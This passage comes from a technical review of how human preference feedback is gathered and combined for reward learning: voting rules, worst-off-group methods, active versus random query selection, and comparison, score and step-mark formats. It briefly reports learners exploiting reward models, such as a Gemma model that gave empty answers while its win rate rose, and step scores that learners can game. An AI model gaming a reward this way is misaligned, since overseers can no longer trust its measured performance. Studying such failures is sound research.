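where $v_k(x)$ is the score of response $x$ on dimension $k$, and $w_{nk}$ is the weight that juror $n$ gives that dimension. In Freedman's test, the dimensions were six moral concerns, including care, equality and authority. A program simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, using weights that Freedman had set by hand. The reward models fitted to their comparisons put 86 to 91 per cent of response pairs in the right order.

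Juries of 30 then voted on three questions under four voting rules. Juries from a single century chose the same response under every rule in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so in only one of three. On a question about gender equality, the mixed jury usually chose the 16th-century favourite under rules that rely on first-place votes, and the 20th-century favourite under the Borda count. The voting rule can therefore matter a lot when jurors have very different values. The test used only three questions and invented raters, so it cannot show how often the rule would matter in practice.

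### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer may care less about the average rater than about the group that a learner serves worst. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF among the methods that take account of groups. It fits a reward model $r_g$ for each group $g$ and looks for the learner $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[r_g(x)\right]$$

Suppose a detailed answer is worth 10 points to a majority and 2 to a minority, and a shorter answer is worth 6 to the majority and 5 to the minority. The rule picks the shorter answer because its lower score is 5, while the detailed answer's is 2.

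However, comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the minority's labels fit equally well if both of its scores are 10 points higher. The majority would then be the worst-off group, and the rule would pick the detailed answer. Someone has to decide what a score of zero means for each group. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) avoids this problem by using head-to-head results, which mean the same thing in every group. Its method picks an option by lottery, with the probabilities set to make the worst head-to-head result in any group as good as possible.

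Both methods can give a tiny group as much influence as a large one. That is good if the group is students who cannot afford college, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How many labels each person must give

Modelling people separately requires more labels from each of them. If every rater answers a query once, a 60 to 40 split between A and B could mean that 60 per cent firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or that everyone is undecided and picks A 60 per cent of the time. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because firm raters always repeat their answer and undecided ones repeat it only 52 per cent of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some answers may reflect no stable preference. If so,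 a model of the individual would preserve noise.

Sharing information between raters makes it easier to model each new one. In Freedman's test, a new juror required only six weights, and Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to fit a model to a new person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) studies how few comparisons each person has to answer when engineers can keep recruiting new people.

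Raters with rare combinations of characteristics remain difficult to represent. The raters in Gordon and colleagues' test data included 9,087 White people but only 54 conservative Hispanic men. Their system will not fill a jury from a group with too few members and prompts the developer to collect more data.

### Whose ratings count

Someone also has to choose the groups and decide how many seats each one gets. A developer could exclude the people a decision affects most, or choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge both dangers, and add that a platform might use its jury to avoid blame for its own policies. They reply that ordinary training makes the same choice implicitly, through whoever happened to label the data. The implicit jury behind their standard classifier was 74 per cent White. If a platform publishes its jury's composition, the people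 affected can at least object to it.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) found that the raters' demographics and how developers handled their disagreements could both change a language model's behaviour.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses anonymous feedback to learn the main directions in which preferences vary, without naming groups. Developers can then adapt the learner to individual users. Anonymity also eases a privacy problem, because a representative jury may require sensitive facts about raters, such as their sexual orientation. But the data cannot determine how much weight each direction deserves when people have to share one learner.

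Discarding all information about who gave which label also has a drawback. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that finding the best single learner for a mixed population may require rater identities that the dataset lacks. Engineers could assign each rater a random identifier and store it with their labels, which would link one person's answers without revealing who they are.

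### When the learner must give one answer

A comment either stays up or comes down, so even a detailed model of disagreement has to end in one decision. *Hidden Consensus* warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target. Keeping raters' judgments separate until the end still has some value, because developers can choose the voting rule openly, and the system of Gordon and colleagues shows how many of the 100 juries would have decided the other way.

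Chatbots have more freedom, because they can adapt to the user, describe several views or give different answers on different occasions. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a learner that always gives the same answer cannot reflect a lack of consensus, and aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size. In the example with three responses, a simple proportional rule would choose A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a different lottery, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat it in an average head-to-head vote. That lottery would always choose A, because A beats both rivals, so 40 per cent of raters would always get their last choice.

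Choosing replies at random, in proportion to raters' preferences, suits matters of taste better than matters of safety. If 40 per cent of raters preferred a reply with instructions for making a weapon, the chatbot would give those instructions in 40 per cent of conversations. The pessimistic score would rule out that reply if the other raters rated it very low, but it would also rule out any harmless reply that a small minority strongly disliked.

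## Do chosen questions beat random ones?

Active selection takes extra computing and engineering, so it is worth using only if chosen queries train a better learner than the same number of random ones. Researchers have compared the two since 2017, and their results range from active selection doing worse than random selection to large gains.

### Early tests on games and robots

Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair they showed to a rater, and kept the ones on which three reward models disagreed most. On some tasks, this rule gave worse results than random choice. They called it a crude approximation and wrote that a rule would ideally estimate the value of the information in each answer. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues found that the same kind of ensemble did no better than random choice on Atari games and slowed down the reward model's updates, so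 they picked their clips at random instead.

Lee and colleagues had more success in B-Pref, where they compared several rules for choosing questions on the four-legged walking task, with ten runs of each. Ensemble disagreement and entropy beat random choice. A rule that spread queries evenly over the available clips did not, and it took longer to run. The simulated rater that could declare ties did so more often on pairs picked by disagreement and entropy, but learners trained on those pairs still earned more reward. Lee and colleagues warn that the effects of such design choices vary between tasks, and this comparison covered only one. Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed the wider literature and judge that rules based on uncertainty often seem to do better than random choice.

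### Questions about behaviour the learner has abandoned

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the weak results. Selection rules choose queries to improve the reward model as a whole, but the learner needs accurate scores only for its current behaviour. Many robotics systems store the learner's past behaviour and draw queries from the whole store. Reward models may disagree most about clips of things the learner no longer does.

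Suppose half of the stored clips show old behaviour and half show recent behaviour. The reward model's average error is 6 points on the old clips and 2 on the recent ones, and a batch of labels halves the error on whichever kind it covers. Labelling old clips reduces the average error across all stored clips from 4 points to 2.5, while labelling recent clips reduces it only to 3.5. But if the learner now repeats its old behaviour 2 per cent of the time, the average error on what it does is 2.08 points. Labelling old clips reduces that to 2.02, while labelling recent clips reduces it to 1.10.

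Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simple task where the learner had to cross a square to reach a goal. Whether they picked queries at random from the whole store or by ensemble disagreement, the clips mostly showed places the learner no longer visited. Using only recent clips gave much better results.

Their full method picks queries at random from roughly the ten most recent attempts at a task. It also trains the learner more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled clip into several shorter ones. On six simulated walking, running and standing tasks, the method clearly beat PEBBLE, which chose queries by disagreement from the whole store of experience. Tests of the separate parts showed that recent queries helped, but the extra training on recent experience was also essential. Learners did worse when 20 or 50 per cent of the queries came from the whole store.

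This explanation does not fit all the early failures. Hu and colleagues point out that the problem does not arise in on-policy methods, which take their queries from current behaviour. The 2017 system was on-policy. Ibarz and colleagues also drew their later clips from the latest round of training, so outdated queries probably don't explain why selection failed there. DUO, a method cited in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), combines the two aims by looking for queries that are diverse, uncertain and on-policy.

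### A tenfold saving in labels

Asghari and colleagues report the largest gain. Their learner was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model, already trained on example answers. The simulated rater was a reward model built from the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The learner trained on 200,000 prompts, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, with one query for each. After training, the rater compared the learner's answers to 1,000 new prompts with the original model's. The win rate was the average probability that the rater preferred the learner's answer.

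They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | When labels arrive | Which two responses the rater sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | In one batch, before the learner changes | Two random responses from the original model |
| Periodic | In rounds of 25,600, after which the reward model and learner train again from their starting versions | Two random responses from the latest learner |
| Online | 64 at a time, with small updates to both models after each batch | Two chosen at random from 16 by the current learner |
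| Information-directed | As in the online algorithm | The two of the 16 on which an ensemble disagrees most |

The ensemble consists of 100 small networks attached to one large reward model and adds less than 5 per cent to the number of parameters. Each member adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trained one, so the members' predictions differ at first and converge as labels arrive. The program picks one of the 120 possible pairs of sixteen responses with the infomax rule of Dwaracherla and colleagues, applied here while the learner is also changing.

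The task in one prompt was to classify a comment about the water in vegetables as positive or negative. The ensemble disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about "positive" and "Neutral". A rater's choice between the first two gives almost no information about which answer is right. If 12 of the 16 responses were "positive" and 4 were "neutral", 72 of the 120 possible pairs would contain the same answer twice, so random choice would waste 60 per cent of its queries.

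In earlier systems that updated continuously, the learner improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues rewarded a response by its predicted chance of beating a rival, minus one half. They found that adding a small positive number to every reward prevented the decline. Without it, they had to go back to an earlier version of the learner or train more slowly, both of which hurt performance.

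The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline algorithm's performance with 200,000 labels. That would save about $180,000 if human labels cost a dollar each, or about $1,800 if AI labels cost a cent each.

### How much of the saving comes from selection

The tenfold figure compares the complete new system with collecting all the labels at once, so it also includes the benefit of continuous updating. Comparing the online and information-directed algorithms tests selection better. Both update after every 64 labels and draw 16 responses per prompt, but they differ in which pair the rater sees and in the design of the reward model's last layers. The more complex layers did not help the other algorithms, so the choice of pair probably explains most of the difference in performance.

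The information-directed algorithm did better than the online one, which is good evidence that selecting questions helps with this rater. Asghari and colleagues say that continuous updating and selection each bring enormous gains, but they give only a combined figure. They also report that earlier selection methods for language models reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five. If selection did the same here, the other changes would account for a further factor of two to five.

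They also project that the saving will grow to a factor of 1,000 when the new algorithm has a million labels. For this they fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate after $n$ labels:

$$w(n)=1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50 per cent, and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If $b$ is $k$ times as large for the new algorithm as for the offline one, the saving grows in proportion to $n^{k-1}$. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply that $k$ is about 2.2. If $k$ were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

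The projection also requires the offline curve to hold for a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 training prompts allowed. The formula assumes that both algorithms eventually win every comparison. But an offline reward model is trained only on the original model's responses, so the offline algorithm might level off well below a 100% win rate, and then no number of labels would let it catch up. The thousandfold saving therefore depends heavily on the formula, unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured.

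### Small learners trained without a reward model

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from choosing queries rather than picking them at random. It tested four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained with DPO, which adjusts the learner directly on the labels. The current learner generated the candidates, and reward models or GPT-5 models rated them. Chosen and random queries had the same label budget and training time.

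Their rule has two steps. It first picks the prompts on which the learner's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the learner is least certain what to write. For those prompts it then picks the pairs with the largest gap in *implicit reward*, which for a response $y$ is

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the current learner writes $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that its starting version does, and $\beta$ is a constant. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. The rule therefore prefers pairs that the learner already treats very differently, whereas entropy sampling with a reward model prefers close calls.

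With GPT-5-mini as the rater, random queries led to higher win rates against the starting model in all four of these tests:

| Task and learner | Random queries | Chosen queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness, Llama 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions, Qwen 7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |

Results with other raters were more mixed. On harmlessness, chosen queries had a higher average win rate than random ones in six of the 12 combinations of rater and learner, and a lower one in the other six. On general instructions, random queries had the higher average in six of nine combinations.

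Selection also lengthened each cycle of choosing queries and updating the learner from 9 seconds to 181. If a processor costs three dollars an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents. That is much less than a human label at a dollar or more, but far more than an AI label at under a cent. A live rater would also have to wait.

One possible advantage of chosen queries was that they made learners less likely to collapse. Some learners lost general ability during training while their win rate rose. By the end of one run, a Gemma model gave an empty response to all 16 sampled prompts, yet its win rate was above 70 per cent under the reward model that trained it. On harmlessness, with this reward model as the rater, random queries lowered Gemma's accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, while chosen queries left it unchanged. With a weaker reward model, accuracy fell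 by 12.4 points with random queries and 0.4 points with chosen ones.

Oh and colleagues suggest that choosing queries may make training more stable for fragile models. The evidence is weak because each average comes from three runs. One run that lost 28 points and two that lost nothing would give almost exactly the average and spread they report for the first of these comparisons. Chosen queries also did not always prevent collapse. On general instructions with the weaker reward model, Llama lost 9.4 points on average with chosen queries and gained 1.1 with random ones.

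### Nine ways to choose a pair

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of responses. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote one response each. A reward model with an ensemble estimated the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. The method being tested then picked two responses, a large language model judged them, and the reward model trained on the result before the next batch of prompts.

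To compare the resulting datasets, Melikidze and colleagues used each one to train an 8-billion-parameter learner directly with DPO, and separately to train a new reward model. The learner's score is its average gain on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and human preference. The reward model's score is its gain on a benchmark called RewardBench 2. Both are in percentage points:

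| Rule | The pair it picks | Responses judged per prompt | Learner | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaQwen | One response from a large Qwen model, one from a small one | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | The best response under one plausible set of scores, the worst under another | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair that could plausibly have the largest gap | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
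| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Random | Any two | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best responses under two plausible sets of scores | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Infomax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
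| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its most dangerous rival | 2 | +1.6 | +23.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.8 points between learners as chance. By that standard, all three established selection rules (infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB) trained worse learners than random choice did. The four rules designed to select pairs that differ greatly in quality all trained much better learners. Learners trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either of the study's two new rules, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, outperformed learners trained on 60,000 random pairs.

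More than half of the new rules' lead over random choice came from AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark for human preference. On mathematics, double reverse Thompson sampling gained 5.5 points and random choice gained 2.4. The two new rules were also among the best with two other direct training methods, IPO and SimPO. Random choice did much better with those methods than with DPO, but only on large datasets.

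DeltaQwen, which trained the best learner, uses no labels and always treats the large model's response as the better one. A query with such a predictable answer would teach a reward model little about preferences, but direct training also uses the two responses as examples of what to write and what to avoid. A clear contrast may be more useful here than a slight one. The reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs did far worse than one trained on random pairs, probably because all its examples came from the same two models.

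### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Candidates | What the rule looks for | What the labels train | Compared with random queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and colleagues | Recent clips | Disagreement | Reward model | Worse on some tasks |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Recent clips | Disagreement | Reward model | No better |
| Lee and colleagues | All past clips | Disagreement or entropy | Reward model | Better on one task |
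| Asghari and colleagues | 16 responses by the learner | Disagreement | Reward model | Better |
| Oh and colleagues | Responses by the learner | Uncertain prompts, then large gaps | Learner | No consistent difference |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 responses by other models | Disagreement (infomax) | Either | Worse for the learner, similar for the reward model |
| Melikidze and colleagues | The same 30 | Large gaps | Either | Better for both |

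The results conflict partly because the labels train different things. In the test by Melikidze and colleagues, infomax picked one set of pairs, which did 3 points worse than random pairs when used to train the learner directly and about 2 points better when used to train a reward model. The 3-point loss is well outside the range of chance, but the 2-point gain is just inside it. An informative label also influences more of the training when there is a reward model. Asghari and colleagues use their reward model to score other responses to the same prompts, as well as responses to a further batch of prompts that no rater sees. In direct training, a label affects the learner only through its own pair. Asghari and colleagues also tried training without a reward model and could not get competitive results.

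The selection rule matters at least as much. With the same prompts, candidates and judge, the learner gained between 1.6 and 13.7 points depending on the rule, and random choice fell in the middle. A result for one rule is therefore weak evidence about selection in general, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one rule.

Oh and colleagues' rule also looked for large gaps in quality between responses, but it did not produce the gains that Melikidze and colleagues found. One likely reason is that it measured those gaps using the learner's implicit reward. At the start of training, the learner and its starting version are identical, so every response has an implicit reward of zero and the rule cannot distinguish between pairs. Melikidze and colleagues trained a separate reward model to estimate quality. Their candidates also came from 30 models of very different sizes, which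 makes large gaps easier to find than among several attempts by one learner. Finally, Oh and colleagues selected prompts as well as pairs. Prompts on which a learner is uncertain what to write may often be open-ended, such as requests for a story, and comparing responses to them gives less information about quality in general.

The choice of baseline explains why the tenfold saving looks so large, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. Asghari and colleagues still found that selection helped when both algorithms used current responses and updated continuously, and Oh and colleagues compared their two kinds of query under similar conditions.

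Another explanation, which Oh and colleagues favour, is that modern language models already know so much that training only needs to adjust their style, and random pairs are enough for that. If so, selection should help less as learners get stronger. Across studies, however, the learners that benefited most from selection had 8 and 9 billion parameters, more than any Oh and colleagues tested. None of these experiments included a very large model, so such models could still behave differently.

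Poor estimates of uncertainty may account for some of the failures. An ensemble of three reward models, as in the 2017 system, gives a much rougher estimate than an ensemble of 100. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* describes getting good uncertainty estimates for large reward models as a key challenge. It also notes that researchers dispute the value of dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and needs less compute than an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026) finds that the starting model matters too. Most earlier studies built their reward models from general-purpose language models, and would probably have done better with models already tuned for scoring responses.

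None of these studies reports a comparison of chosen and random queries in which people answered both. Asghari and colleagues use the same simulated rater to answer queries and to grade the finished learner, so the learner scores better if it picks up the rater's peculiar preferences. Infomax might lose some of its advantage with human raters, because they may guess on difficult pairs. Rules that choose pairs with large gaps might do better with people than with simulated raters, because people find such pairs easier to judge, but nobody has shown this.

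### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would use the same starting learner, the same prompts and continuous collection in every condition. For each prompt, the current learner would write 16 responses, and one of three rules would pick the pair to compare: random choice, the greatest ensemble disagreement, or the largest predicted gap. Under each rule, half of the learners would train through a reward model and half directly on the labels, which makes six conditions. The same pool of people would answer all the queries without knowing which rule had picked them. Other people would compare the finished learners, and standard benchmarks would show whether any had collapsed.

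Each condition would need about ten runs. In the more stable tests of Oh and colleagues, win rates varied by roughly 3 points between runs. With that much variation, a difference between two rules must reach almost 7 points to be distinguishable from chance with three runs per condition, but only 3 points with ten. But sixty runs with 20,000 human labels each would cost at least $1.2 million at a dollar per label, so researchers would first have to use simulated raters to eliminate the weaker conditions.

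A team that only wants to know which rule trains the best reward model can find out for much less money. It could have people label 5,000 pairs from each of the three rules, train a reward model on each set, and test all three models on 2,000 more human labels. That would cost about 17,000 dollars and measure each model's accuracy to within about 2 percentage points. The test pairs must be a random sample of the current learner's responses, because pairs picked by one of the rules would favour the model trained on similar pairs.

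## Comparisons, scores, rankings and marks on single steps

After choosing which outputs to show, engineers have to decide what to ask about them. A rater could compare two chatbot answers, score each from 1 to 7, rank several, or mark the sentence where an answer goes wrong. These formats take different amounts of time and often produce different verdicts on the same outputs.

### What comparisons and scores can record

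Comparisons don't require raters to share a scale. If a lenient rater gives a poor answer 5 out of 7 and a strict rater gives a good answer 4, a reward model trained on the pooled scores learns that the poor answer is better. In a direct comparison, both raters would have picked the good one. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the popularity of comparisons to the assumption that people find them easier.

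A comparison does not show how much better one output is, or whether either is any good, as Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. If a robot falls over in both clips, a rater can at most call a tie, which is the same label two perfect clips would get. Scores also cover more pairs, since scoring ten outputs gives an order for up to 45 pairs, while ten comparisons cover only ten.

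Ranking answers takes less reading than comparing every pair separately, but it can yield less information. A rater who ranks four answers reads four texts and settles all six pairs, while six separate comparisons would require twelve readings. The six results from a ranking partly repeat each other, because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking must also put A above C. A ranking of four answers therefore carries at most 4.6 bits of information, compared with 6 for six separate comparisons.

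Christiano and colleagues tested whether scores or comparisons train better learners. Their scores were each clip's exact reward total, not human ratings, so the test shows which labels are easier to learn from and not which ones people give more reliably. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the reward model had trouble predicting them. The researchers avoided this difficulty on the Atari games by reducing each reward to little more than its sign. Scores and comparisons still gave different results on the games, but neither was consistently better.

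### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. Thirteen people scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgments on each item and checked whether the scores implied the same verdict as the comparison:

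| Result | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| Scores tied, comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Scores had a winner, comparison tied | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the contradictions involve a tie in one form and a winner in the other. But where both forms produced a winner, the winners differed on a third of the pairs. Overall, the verdicts matched 41 per cent of the time, which is not much better than the 33 per cent expected from unrelated verdicts with the same proportions of ties and wins.

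The form of the question explains only part of this, because different people answered and people often disagree anyway. When a fourth person compared a pair, their answer matched the combined judgment of the other three only 62.7 per cent of the time, even counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Bansal and colleagues also had raters score two answers shown side by side. These scores contradicted the separate ones on 58 per cent of pairs, although both used a scale from 1 to 7. Either seeing another answer changes how people judge, or any two rounds of rating would differ about this much. Repeating one form with new raters would have shown which explanation was right.

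There is some evidence that raters apply different standards when they compare answers than when they score them. For one pair, the people who compared the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people who scored them marked the denser one down.

The form of feedback used in the final evaluation also affects which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to new prompts. When people compared the picked answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate was 33.9 per cent without a reward model, 39.2 with the one trained on scores and 45.1 with the one trained on comparisons. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 5 points for the model trained on scores and 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons. A team that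 both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate their advantage over scores.

### What a minute of rating yields

Findings differ on whether comparing or scoring is quicker or easier. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about ten seconds per answer, and comparing was not significantly faster than scoring. The comparisons involved about twice as much reading, so the decision itself was probably quicker. Participants also found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous. *Comparative Separation* (2026) cites research on estimating the work in software tasks, where comparisons took less effort than scores and models trained on them were at least as accurate. Kharyal and colleagues cite a study in which people found rating clips of behaviour less demanding than comparing them. Comparing videos may be harder because a rater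 has to keep track of two at once.

Clip length also matters. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, while with longer clips, rating time grew roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips were much more useful per clip for training the reward model but much less useful per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which rating time was roughly proportional to length.

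A simple model shows why a middle length is best. Let a query take $a$ seconds to understand plus $b$ seconds for every second of clip, and let the information grow with the square root of the length $L$, as an example of diminishing returns. The yield per second of a rater's time is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{L}}{a+bL}$$

which is highest when $L = a/b$, the length at which raters spend as long watching as getting their bearings. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 1, the best clip lasts two seconds and yields 0.35 units per second. A clip of a tenth of a second yields 0.15, and one of eight seconds yields 0.28.

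The best clip length also depends on the task. Longer Atari clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. For a hopping robot, Kharyal and colleagues used clips of up to 200 steps because 50 were too few to judge the behaviour. They avoided much longer clips because it is harder to train reward models on them.

### Learning from ratings

Kharyal and colleagues designed their method, R4, to use ratings without assuming that the steps on the scale are equal. Raters sort clips into ordered classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". In each round of training, the program takes one clip from every class, ranks the clips by the reward model's predicted scores, and compares these ranks with the raters' order:

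$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(\hat R_i - c_i\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of classes, $c_i$ is the class number of clip $i$, with classes numbered from 0, and $\hat R_i$ is the clip's predicted rank. If the model puts the bad clip above the neutral one, the ranks are 1, 0 and 2 instead of 0, 1 and 2, and the loss is 2/3. In practice, R4 uses smoothed ranks so that training can reduce the loss gradually. An earlier rating method, RbRL, needs fixed boundaries between classes and pulls every clip in a class towards the same score. R4 uses only the order of the classes, so clips in the same class can keep different scores.

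The classes can also change as the learner improves. At first nearly all its behaviour is poor, so fine distinctions between bad attempts are useful. In one simulated walking task, the first 40 ratings used eight classes for rewards below 100 (out of a possible 1,000), and later ratings used three.

On four of six robot tasks with simulated ratings, R4 earned significantly more reward than all four other methods, three of which learned from comparisons. On two-legged walking, R4 averaged 737, compared with 627 for the method of Hu and colleagues, which asks only about recent behaviour, and 246 for PEBBLE. Each method got the same number of labels, so a person would have had to watch twice as many clips for the comparison methods. However, the simulated rater sorted clips into as many as 17 classes without error, which people could not do. Each of its labels could give up to about 4.1 bits,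 while a comparison gives at most 1 unless it allows ties.

R4 also collects more ratings early in training and selects a mix of promising and ordinary clips. On two of three tasks, R4 did about as well without these features. The rival methods did no better with them, and sometimes did worse.

In a study, eight people each rated a fixed set of clips for one or two tasks. They could choose their own scale and extend it if they saw something worse than their lowest rating, and they used between 4 and 12 classes. With 100 of each person's ratings, R4 trained the hopping robot to an average reward of 1,410, against 724 for RbRL. Participants reported a workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study did not test comparisons or the early-heavy schedule. It also trained a separate reward model for each person, so it did not have to combine ratings from strict and lenient raters.

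### Ties, slight preferences and forced choices

A rater who sees no difference between two outputs should be able to say so. In Bradley-Terry training, a label changes the estimated score gap in proportion to $\mu_A - p$, where $\mu_A$ is the recorded answer and $p$ is the predicted probability that A wins. If the model already scores two outputs equally, a tie ($\mu_A = 0.5$) leaves the gap at zero. A forced choice makes $\mu_A - p$ either 0.5 or -0.5, which moves the gap in a random direction. These changes cancel out over thousands of similar pairs, but with a few hundred labels they add noise.

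Unlike a tie, an answer of "cannot compare" gives no information about the gap in quality between two clips, so Christiano and colleagues discarded such answers and kept ties. Treating them as ties would teach the reward model that two confusing clips are equally good. Christiano and colleagues say ties are informative as long as they are not too common. Bansal and colleagues, whose AI judge called a tie on 47 per cent of pairs, removed ties before training because their version of the loss could not handle them.

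Forced choices do more harm when engineers treat them as absolute judgments. In one type of query studied in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a person picks the safer of two robot actions, and the program marks the chosen action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable. If both actions would break a vase, the person picks at random and the robot learns that one way of breaking it is acceptable. If both are safe, the robot learns to avoid a harmless action.

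An option such as "slightly better" lets raters show some of the strength of preference that a score would. Engineers could set $\mu_A$ to 0.75 for a slight preference and 0.95 for a strong one, which correspond to score gaps of about 1.1 and 2.9. Kharyal and colleagues cite research in which graded comparisons worked better than a strict choice between two options. The grades help only if raters would give the same grade to the same comparison again.

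### Marks on steps and marks on results

A single judgment on a long piece of reasoning does not show where the reasoning went wrong. If a ten-step solution ends in the wrong answer, a mark on the result applies to all ten steps, including the correct ones. A solution can also earn full marks because two errors cancel out. *Process supervision* marks individual steps instead, and a reward model trained on these marks is called a *process reward model*.

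In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of solutions to mathematics problems to produce the PRM800K dataset. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) credits the dataset with showing that human judgments of steps can substantially improve process reward models. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that marks on steps substantially outperformed marks on results in that work and in an earlier study.

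*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that labels usually record only the position of the first mistake because it is unclear what counts as correct afterwards. A later step can follow logically from a false result and still be wrong. With ten steps there are eleven possible labels, including "no mistake", so a label carries up to 3.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for "right" or "wrong". The rater can also stop reading at the first mistake. But a person may need minutes to follow the argument, while a program can check a numerical answer with almost no effort.

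Researchers have therefore looked for ways to label steps without people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, which takes a solution up to a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and labels the step with the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed after step 3 and only one of eight after step 4, step 4 is probably wrong. At eight attempts per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 attempts. The labels can also be misleading, because a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good step.

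In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a model to mark individual steps without step labels. The model checks and marks each step of a solution, then predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction, but the prediction is more accurate when the model has checked the steps well, so it learns to check them carefully. A model with 4 billion parameters became good at marking steps after training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong.

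These methods need a final answer that someone can verify, so they would not help with a legal argument or a piece of advice. Human step marks would be most valuable in such cases, but *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* notes that it can be hard to define a correct step there. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned step scores can be biased and that learners can exploit them, whereas a reliable check of the final answer is hard to cheat. Where such a check exists, it makes sense to keep it as the main reward and supplement it with step marks.

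### Reasons attached to a preference

Asking raters to explain their choice between two long answers may add little time, because they have already noticed what is wrong with the answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had raters highlight passages they liked or disliked, tick reasons from a list, and then choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9 per cent longer than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison.

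The language model that wrote the answers then revised the disliked passages one at a time. Each revision and the version before it formed a training pair. Raters marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer on average, so one query produced about ten pairs instead of one.

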